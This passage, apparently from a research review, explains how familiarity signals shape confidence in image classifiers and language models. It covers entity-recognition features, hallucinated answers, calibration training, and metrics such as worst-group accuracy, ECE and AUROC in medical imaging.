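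They also measured why it sometimes fails. Extreme inputs of the kind in the proof contributed less than overlap, in which an unfamiliar image produces nearly the same final features as a training image. The white house that a classifier labelled as snow is an example, and changing the softmax formula would not have helped there.

### When familiar features are missing

A network is usually less confident about a new kind of object. Its highest logit is usually lower, and this works well as a sign of novelty. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) set out to explain why. They argue that confidence drops because the network finds less of what it has learned to look for, rather than because it responds to something new in the image.

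Each feature in the last hidden layer measures how strongly some learned pattern is present, and each logit is a weighted sum of the features:

ℓ_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j

Suppose fur and a snout each add 3 to the logit for "dog", ears and a tail each add 2, and the system rejects any image whose highest logit is below 6. A dog in full view scores 10. A drone scores perhaps 1, so the system correctly rejects it, even though the network has no feature for rotors.

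This way of detecting novelty should produce two kinds of error. If the dog is behind a sofa with only its ears and tail showing, it scores 4, and the system rejects a familiar animal as new. If the drone hovers beside a dog in full view, the dog's features still add up to 10, so the system accepts the picture as familiar and misses the drone.

Dietterich and Guyer first counted how many features each image strongly activated in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those six classes activated about ten features on average, while images from the other four classes activated about six features.

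Next, they checked whether the missing features belonged to the object or to the background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and blurred only the object in each test image. Features that became weaker must have been responding to the object. Across 857 images of seven new kinds of object, weaker activity in these object features explained nearly all the variation in how novel the images seemed. For the image with the lowest score, the highest logit was about 7.5 below its usual level, and these features accounted for 6.2 of that.

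They tested the false alarm by blurring the known objects, which they treated as an extreme form of hiding. With sharp images, a randomly chosen known object scored higher than a randomly chosen new one 67% of the time. After the known objects were blurred, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

That result agrees with the hypothesis but doesn't rule out the alternative. A blurred patch in the middle of a sharp photograph is itself unusual, so a network that responded to novelty might also give it a low score. Hiding a dog behind an ordinary sofa would be a better test, because nothing in the picture would be new. By the same reasoning, a network would miss a new object beside a familiar one, but Dietterich and Guyer did not test this. They suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately when familiar and new objects are likely to appear together.

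They also predicted that training on more classes would give a network more informative features and so make new objects easier to detect. When they added 80 classes to a network that had to recognise ten, its score for telling known objects from new ones rose from 0.757 to 0.886. The new objects still activated fewer features than the known ones did.

For comparison, Dietterich and Guyer cite a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, who raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines. A kitten raised with vertical lines would play with a rod held upright but ignore it when it was held level. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that networks may likewise detect only the kinds of variation present in their training data.

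### New classes that resemble known ones

If confidence depends on familiar features, a new class should be most dangerous when it shares many features with a known one. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". One of its examples is a poisonous mushroom that a classifier confidently mistakes for a similar edible one.

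Lang and colleagues trained networks on 745 bird species and tested them on species at seven distances from those birds in the biological family tree. When the new birds were closely related to the training species, a known bird had a higher top logit than a new one only 68% of the time. Detection of new species generally improved with distance, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than distantly related animals. The researchers suggest this is because plants often appear in the background of bird photographs, so a network may have learned features for leaves without having a class for them.

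Similarity to the known classes affects detection much more than the number of new classes does. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze and colleagues found that choosing new classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered detection scores by 5–6% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Increasing the number of new classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered them by only about 0.6%. Similarity also affected Hein's digit reader, which was more confident about letters than about clothing. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that characters from other alphabets were harder to tell apart from digits than noise was, and interprets this as support for the familiarity hypothesis.

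All of this fits the hypothesis, but most of it also fits other explanations. Two related species differ in only a few details, so even a network that responded directly to novelty would have few differences to detect. The plants are stronger evidence, because a plant looks nothing like a bird and such a network should flag it easily. But that study did not test the explanation by removing the plants from the training backgrounds.

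Dietterich and Guyer's own data provide more specific support. In the new images that seemed least novel, the object features supporting the chosen class were stronger than they usually are in real members of that class. By this measure, these objects were better examples of the class than most of its actual members.

Lang and colleagues also tried to weaken the trap by discouraging the network from learning features that related species share. For closely related birds, this raised the detection score from 68.0% to 69.9%. But training that encouraged such features also raised the score, to 69.3%, so the improvement does not confirm that shared features were the cause. A second measure of detection more clearly favoured discouraging them, so the idea may still have some merit.

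### What newer networks show

Many of these experiments used small images and older networks. The proof also doesn't apply directly to many newer image models, such as vision transformers, because they use curved functions instead of ReLU and rescale their signals between layers.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tested five networks trained on ImageNet, including large recent ones. The results suggest that a network may pick up more about an unfamiliar object than its logits show. In a network with a thousand classes, each class gives most of the many features a weight close to zero. If a drone activates a feature that helps the network recognise helicopters, that feature adds almost nothing to the logit for "dog". The final step therefore discards information that is present in the last hidden layer.

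For one class in a large network called Hiera-H, the researchers compared 40 images of known objects with the 40 unknown images that the network had most confidently put in that class. The average logits were 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unknown ones, too close to tell the groups apart reliably. But the features behind those logits looked clearly different. When the researchers also compared each image's features with the class average, the known images scored 0.65 and the unknown ones 0.37. Typical unknown images are probably easier to detect, since these were chosen as the most misleading for that class.

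This partly supports the familiarity hypothesis, since confidence based on logits seems to depend on familiar features. But it limits the hypothesis too, because the network's internal activity can still contain signs of novelty, unlike in the white house example.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also question whether unfamiliar inputs generally produce weaker features. Some studies have found weaker features and others stronger ones, and the pattern varies between networks and even between classes. The shrinking signals that Kang's team found may therefore explain how the networks they tested behave, but not how newer ones do.

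Results from small datasets can also be misleading about how well the extra output for "none of these" compares with other methods. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) compared it with methods that train a network to produce weak features for examples of unknown things. Those methods did well on small datasets. On ImageNet, where some of the unknown examples closely resembled known classes, they also weakened the features of those known classes, and accuracy on them fell. The extra output avoided this problem and was more reliable at both scales, although it still depends on which unknown things the developer thinks to include.

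Training on far more data hasn't removed the problem either. Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of captioned images and can sort pictures into any list of classes a user supplies. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that they are still vulnerable to objects outside that list. A model may have trained on thousands of pictures of drones, but if the user's list contains only "dog", "cat" and "horse", a softmax over those names will divide 100% of the probability among them even when the picture shows a drone.

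## Familiarity signals inside language models

A classifier that can only choose between "dog", "cat" and "horse" has no way to flag an unfamiliar picture. A chatbot can say that it doesn't know, but to do so at the right times it needs an internal signal that it lacks the answer. Researchers have found signals inside several language models that separate famous names from obscure or invented ones. These signals detect unfamiliar names very well, but they are much worse at predicting whether an answer will be right.

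### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the other names.

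A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. The researchers recorded this list, x, at the last token of each name. A sparse autoencoder then rewrote it as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

Here d_j is a fixed direction for feature j, a_j is how active that feature is on this input, and b is a constant. Most of the a_j are zero for any one input.

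The researchers scored each feature by subtracting the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. A feature activated by 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find a general signal rather than one that only worked for films, they compared each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the feature for which it was highest. They chose a known-name feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

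The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These tended to activate the unknown-name features more and the known-name features less.

To find out whether the features affect behaviour, they steered the chat version of the model by adding a feature's direction to its internal activity:

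x_new = x + α d_j

The researchers set α to about twice the usual length of x, which is a very large change. Gemma 2 2B normally declined some of their 100 questions about unknown names, but it declined nearly all of them when they added the unknown-name feature. It also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, whom it normally declined to discuss. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction. Steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

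The sparse autoencoder learned its features from the base model, which had not yet had the chat training that teaches a model to decline. Chat training therefore probably used a signal that already existed.

The features also affected how the model retrieved facts. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", early heads gather the name into its last token, and later heads carry the relevant fact from there to "by", where the model predicts the next word. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads put more weight on a name when it was known. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced that weight, even for known names, and adding the known-name feature increased it.

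Asking the model directly was less informative. It still leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name. Steering with the two features moved this answer in the expected directions, but only slightly.

### Declining by default

Researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in 2024 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They built a substitute network that imitates Haiku but does much of its processing with 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. For each prompt they studied, they drew a graph of which features raised or lowered the activity of others. They then checked the graph by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

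Michael Batkin is a made-up name. When Haiku continued a text that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", since a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and wrote that it had no definitive record of him.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any chat between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so Haiku declines questions by default. A name makes declining more likely, because general features for names activate "unknown name" features unless something suppresses them.

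Michael Jordan's name activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which reduce the activity of the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the researchers boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" instead.

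The mechanism misfired on a question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Asked to name one of his papers, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers substantially reduced the activity of these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

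| Question | The "can't answer" signal | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Known-answer features suppressed it | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Nothing suppressed it | Declined |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors | Known-answer features were inactive, so it stayed on | Declined |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active known-answer features helped suppress it | Gave a paper by other people |

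Suppose, with invented numbers, that every chat sets the "can't answer" signal to 5, and the model declines if the signal stays above zero. Recognising Jordan subtracts 8, recognising Karpathy subtracts 6, and Batkin's name subtracts nothing, so the model answers about Jordan and Karpathy and declines to answer about Batkin. This can go wrong because the model would try to name a paper by Karpathy even if it hadn't stored the title of one.

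Lindsey and colleagues found only part of a more complicated mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The substitute network copies Haiku's attention patterns, so the method doesn't explain how Haiku forms them. To change Haiku's behaviour, they usually had to activate features much more strongly than the original prompts did. Boosting the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The Karpathy error is a single case, so it shows that Haiku can invent an answer this way but not how often it does.

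### Strong pushes and natural levels

Pushing a feature strongly can change a model's behaviour through routes the model doesn't normally use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), Che and Li therefore tested the two Gemma features at the levels they reach on ordinary questions.

They paired questions about known and unknown names. In the question about the known name, they set the unknown-name feature to the level it had reached on the unknown name, and then checked how much more often the model declined. They expressed the result as a share of the natural difference:

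strength = (declines on known names after the change − declines on known names before it) / (declines on unknown names − declines on known names before the change)

For example, suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones. If the change raises the rate for known names to 15%, the strength is 5/50, or 0.1. A feature that fully accounted for the behaviour would have a strength of 1.

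Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect Ferrando's team reported, but at natural levels both features produced only a small fraction of the difference in refusals. Gemma answers questions less accurately when they use a rare alias instead of a common name. Setting the known-name feature in alias questions to the level it has with the common name did not restore the lost accuracy.

Gemma may still use familiarity, because several parts of a network can carry the same information and changing one of them may do little. Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference in internal activity between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-name value of this signal to a known name reproduced much of the behaviour, but removing it from an unknown name had little effect. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino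 on Alibaba's Qwen models, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration but disabling several features led to more invented answers.

The evidence that these models contain a familiarity signal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any one published feature makes them decline to answer.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The clearest measurements of the gap between familiarity and knowledge come from tests of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four versions with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. For each of four groups (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), he collected 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. He measured how concentrated the network's activity was on a few internal units before it began to answer, rather than looking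 for single features.

Given a random famous name and a random invented one, this measure ranked them correctly 95% to 100% of the time, depending on the group and the model. It separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well, so it wasn't just detecting odd spellings.

Even the smallest model had this near-perfect signal, but a strict judge found that it didn't describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. The strict judge counted some answers as wrong because they were cut off, but a more lenient one still credited the smallest model with only 6 athletes and the largest with 33. So the familiarity signal was already as strong as the test could measure in the smallest model, while accuracy kept improving with size.

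Brzezinka also tried to separate right from wrong answers about famous athletes. A detector trained on the largest model's internal activity did best, scoring 0.93 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but the results varied too much between models to be reliable. Ferrando's team had similar difficulty with a related Gemma chat model, where the best feature they found for separating right from wrong answers scored 0.73 and also responded to text about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

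The Bielik models also made little use of their familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, they refused twice and hedged once. Whether a model declines to answer depends on its training as well as on what it can detect.

Ferrando and colleagues chose their names in a way that makes this gap harder to see. They counted a name as known if the model could supply at least two facts about it, so the label combined recognition with knowledge. They discarded names for which the model got just one fact right or had some other mixed result, and these probably included many that the model recognised but could supply few facts about. A detector that separates the two extremes can still fail on names in between, like Karpathy's.

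*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names. NameRank, a test from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), avoids this problem by giving credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the question, so a fluent biography of the wrong person scores zero.

### How far the comparison with people goes

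The Karpathy misfire resembles the altered arithmetic problems in Reder and Ritter's experiment, where people expected to remember an answer because they had often seen the numbers in the question. In both cases, recognising part of a question encourages an answer that the recognition doesn't support. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that people search their memory further when a question feels familiar. Something similar seems to happen in Gemma, where the known-name feature increases the weight that fact-retrieving attention heads put on a name.

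But psychologists asked people how strongly they felt they knew an answer, or whether they expected to remember it, while Lindsey's team recorded whether Haiku answered and how active certain features were. The team didn't measure how confident Haiku was when it attributed a paper to Karpathy, and a model can answer a question while giving its answer a low probability.

People and Haiku may also have different defaults. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default in chats, probably because Anthropic trained it to decline rather than guess. The human experiments don't show that people also begin by assuming they can't answer.

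Researchers also changed familiarity in different ways. Schwartz and Metcalfe showed people a word in advance, which is an ordinary experience, while the AI researchers changed numbers inside a network, often far beyond their usual range. A closer equivalent would be to train a model on extra text that repeatedly mentions a name without stating the relevant fact, then check whether the model declines to answer less often. Until someone runs that test, the claim that familiarity misleads models and people in the same way is only an analogy.

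### Unfamiliar statements and unstable answers

Familiarity may also affect how stable a model's correct judgments are. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They define "epistemic familiarity" as how likely it is that a model's training data included related claims or entities.

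They first asked each model whether a statement was true, false or neither. Then they asked again with 100 other statements placed before the question. Some came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented words, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates.

The retraction rate is the share of initially accepted true statements that a model later stopped accepting. The invented statements generally caused more retractions than the fictional ones, and the rate was often above 50%.

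This is a large effect, but it concerns the familiarity of the surrounding text, not of the statement the model is judging, because the researchers used the same true statements whichever text came before them. They did find recurring themes among the statements that models retracted, including ambiguity, technical terms and obscure concepts, but that analysis was exploratory. A hundred lines of invented words may also mainly lead a model to treat the questions as not being about the real world. And because the models' training data aren't available, the researchers inferred familiarity from the statements' sources instead of measuring it.

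### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If a familiarity signal isn't enough, a developer could train a model to predict directly how likely it is to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models this way in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model predicted its accuracy before answering, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions.

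The researchers compared the trained confidence with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how strongly its probability was concentrated on a few options, whether or not they were correct:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here M is the number of options and p_i is the probability of option i. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

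Suppose a model assigns a probability of 97% to option B and 1% to each of the other three options. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if B is correct and 1% if C is correct.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers asked the models for a number before training but read confidence directly from the network's internal activity afterwards.

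What the models had learned depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The medical test covered subjects missing from the training set, such as ophthalmology. The arithmetic test used a new difficulty level, but one between levels the model had already practised. The table shows how closely one model's confidence followed each property.

| Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
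|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model was often very confident when it consistently chose the same wrong option. Its accuracy on many questions was close to zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine, the models' confidence also switched to following consistency instead of accuracy. Across all 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions grew less similar to the training questions (a correlation of 0.49). Consistency was also easier to learn, since models picked it up earlier in training.

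Consistency is still useful on unfamiliar subjects. If a model is good at a subject, most of its consistent answers are right, which is why the correlation between consistency and accuracy was as high as 0.81 in medicine. But consistency doesn't reveal an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

This is the closest match between models and people in this area. Koriat concluded that a person's confidence tracks how reliably they would make the same choice again, and Yax's team cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian that found much the same for visual judgements. The measures differ, since the human study looked at the chance of repeating an answer and Yax's team looked at how the probability was spread over all the options. People and models face a similar problem, though, because neither can compare a belief with the truth without outside information, so a firmly held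 false belief looks much like a true one.

All ten models were fairly small, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Larger models that reason first may behave differently.

### Answers in the model's own turn

A model's confidence in an answer can also change even if the question and answer stay the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense gave six open models multiple-choice questions with proposed answers and asked how confident they were that each answer was correct. The proposed answer appeared either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply.

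All six models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own. The average increase was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked the model for a percentage, and 27 when they asked it to choose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". Individual results ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 to 46 for the larger Qwen3.

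The models hadn't chosen most of these "own" answers. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so three out of four were wrong. An answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise the models' confidence in it, even though the position carried no information about whether it was right.

The same design makes it hard to judge the remedy Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest, presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it. This did improve calibration, but when three-quarters of the answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve it. Average calibration error doesn't show whether the model also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

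### Recognising an author

Not every model is overconfident about unfamiliar things. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave some of the strongest current models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access or list of candidates. The texts included recent stories, papers and Reddit comments, as well as about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviewers' names had never been made public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews.

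Separately, the researchers gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the author of 1–4% of texts by people they rated 0, compared with 58–61% of texts by people they rated 3. On Reddit, Opus's ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it could identify than the number of posts each account had made.

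Familiarity also affected how much it helped to let a model reason for longer. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 identified Reddit users.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Lowest reasoning effort | Highest reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

The "a little familiar" group had only 19 accounts, so its exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that weak familiarity can indicate knowledge that the model retrieves only with more effort.

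A familiarity rating could still be misleading. In another test, Opus rated 385 of 565 Reddit accounts as familiar but identified only 166 of those 385 from their comments. The researchers then asked it to imitate each account. It later recognised the intended user in at least one imitation for 45% of the familiar accounts it had identified, but for only 4% of the familiar accounts it had not. It seems to have recognised many of these usernames without knowing much about how their owners write.

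The Claude models tended to be underconfident. On the public texts, Fable's confidence averaged 17%, while its accuracy was 27%. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. In the quarter of cases where it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, which implies that it was right in only about 7% of the others. Someone who knew this record could use its reported confidence to pick out most of its correct answers.

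Not every new model is underconfident on this task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did very poorly despite reporting the highest average confidence of the models Desai and colleagues tested. It was at least 80% confident in the wrong person in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable. Someone trying to identify an anonymous author has to rely on this kind of confidence, because they can't ask a model how familiar it is with the author without already knowing the name.

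## Measuring errors on rare cases and the confidence that goes with them

When Claude Fable 5.2 identified authors, its average confidence was 10 points too low, but most of its correct answers could still be identified from its confidence. A single number could not have shown both. Researchers use several measures of accuracy and confidence, but most are averages over all cases, so a small group of rare cases barely affects them.

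### Accuracy within each group

The simplest remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest result:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest value, over all groups g, of (right answers in g) / (cases in g)

In *Performance of multimodal large language models* (2026), five models classified 3,646 bone X-rays as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Only 228 of the images, or 6.3%, showed a malignant tumour.

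| Model | Right on all images | Right on no lesion | Right on benign | Right on malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 75.8% | 91.6% | 64.2% | 28.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 62.1% | 53.3% | 79.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 52.9% | 53.3% | 59.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 20.1% | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.3% | 3.8% | 53.0% | 85.1% |

ChatGPT 5.2 had the best overall accuracy but failed to label seven out of ten malignant tumours as malignant. Its overall accuracy would have been about 74% if it had got every malignant tumour wrong and 80% if it had got every one right.

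Accuracy on malignant tumours alone would also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on them, but it reported a lesion in 96% of the normal images. Its published scores imply that it called about half of all the images malignant, and that only about 11% of those were. Worst-group accuracy shows both problems, at 28.9% for ChatGPT (on malignant tumours) and 3.8% for Claude (on normal bones).

This measure only works for labelled groups. It would not have revealed the chest X-ray classifier's weakness on patients without a chest drain until a radiologist had identified which patients had one.

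### What thirty cases can show

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 30 rare cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^30. For a failure rate of 10%, that is about 4%, which is unlikely but not impossible. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a perfect result on n cases would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A model that gets all 30 rare cases in a test right could still fail on about 10% of such cases. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a tester would need about 300 cases without a failure. If the disease appears in 0.5% of radiographs, a random sample would need about 60,000 radiographs to include 300 cases.

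The same rule applies to a model that never succeeds. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three models detected none of 432 collapsed lungs that radiologists had outlined on chest X-rays. The rule puts the upper limit on their detection rate at 3/432, or 0.7%, so these models almost certainly detect fewer than 1% of such cases.

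*Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of rare bone cancers, has the small-sample problem. It tested three chatbots on 257 X-rays, including normal bones and several types of tumour. A tool based on GPT-4.1 named 80% of osteosarcomas correctly. But that tool and ChatGPT 5.3 named none of the Ewing sarcomas, and a tool based on Gemini named 10.3% of them, which would fit 3 out of 29. If there were 29 images, a tool that recognises about 10% of Ewing sarcomas could still score zero, so the study can't show that the Gemini tool is better at recognising this cancer. All three are clearly poor at it, and they tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

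Testing many small groups creates the opposite problem, because at least one of them is likely to look bad by chance. If a model is truly 90% accurate on each of 20 diseases, and a tester tries it on 30 cases of each, it has a 78% chance of scoring 80% or lower on at least one disease. The tester should try the model on new cases of that disease before concluding that it is weak on it.

### Three measures of confidence

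Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure of calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The medical model MedGemma was 66.3% accurate and 99.2% confident on a balanced set of chest X-rays with and without collapsed lungs, according to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*. Its ECE was 0.329, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

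A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 even if its confidence gives no useful warning of which answers are wrong. For example, a mammographer who is 99.9% confident about every woman she clears, and right 99.9% of the time, is just as confident about the women whose cancers she misses.

AUROC measures resolution. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

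AUROC = P(confidence when right > confidence when wrong) + ½ P(equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings, so halving every rating would leave it the same.

Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a model's scores separate images with a disease from images without it. Qwen, one of the three models that found no collapsed lungs, had an AUROC of 0.586 on this task. Its scores were slightly higher for images that showed a collapsed lung, but never high enough for it to answer "yes". In signal detection terms, its sensitivity was low but not zero, and its criterion was far too strict.

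A risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes when it answers only the cases it is confident enough about. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models reading brain scans, credits Chow's "reject option" with formalising this tradeoff. As coverage falls, risk falls steadily if confidence has good resolution and stays flat if confidence is useless.

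All three measures can look excellent while a model fails on a rare disease. A hypothetical model performs like the radiologist in the earlier set of 10,000 radiographs, identifying 10 of the 50 tumours and making 199 mistakes on the other images. It gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and only 20% to those 199 mistakes. But it mistakes the other 40 tumours for ordinary images, so it gives those wrong answers 99% confidence too.

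| Measure | All 10,000 radiographs | The 50 tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 20% |
| ECE | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Errors among answers given with 99% confidence | 0.4% | 80% |

A hospital that saw only the middle column might let the model handle the 98% of radiographs it was most confident about, which would include every tumour the model had missed.

Calculating the measures separately for the tumours solves this only if there are enough tumours. If 30 rare cases were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.19, because accuracy in a bin of three can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the model got 10 of the 30 right, confidence scores unrelated to correctness could easily produce an AUROC anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72. If it got all 30 right, AUROC would be undefined, because there would be no wrong answers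 to compare with the right ones. Cutting coverage to 20% would leave six cases, and a perfect result on six is compatible with a true failure rate of 39%.

Some models are so poorly calibrated that even an overall average shows it. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, tested several models on brain MRI and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.27 and 0.40. The models' average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 82% to 97%, and the most accurate model was also the most confident when wrong.

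### When the right answer is missing

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be on unusual ones. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 did best, with 82.8% accuracy, 80.9% confidence and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04.

The researchers then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. The other four models chose it 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-4o chose it most often, although it had been less accurate and more overconfident than GPT-5 on the original questions.

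These low rates may exaggerate the problem. The researchers removed the right answer but left the description of the patient unchanged, so a model could have had all the information needed to determine that the right answer wasn't listed. "None of these" would have been a more accurate option. The same issue affects another part of the study. Warnings that details might be missing hardly changed the models' confidence, but no details were missing, so there was little reason for their confidence to fall.

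### The right level without resolution

For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Lee tested six models in July 2026 on three community-college students' answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Each model received all three texts, matched them to the writers' ages and genders, and rated its confidence in each match from 0 to 100.

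The texts go against stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote formally and was unsure whether he was happy, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. The first two columns below come from tests in which Lee did not say where the texts came from. The correlations also include three versions with an added description or hint.

| Model | Accuracy (33% by chance) | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
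|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
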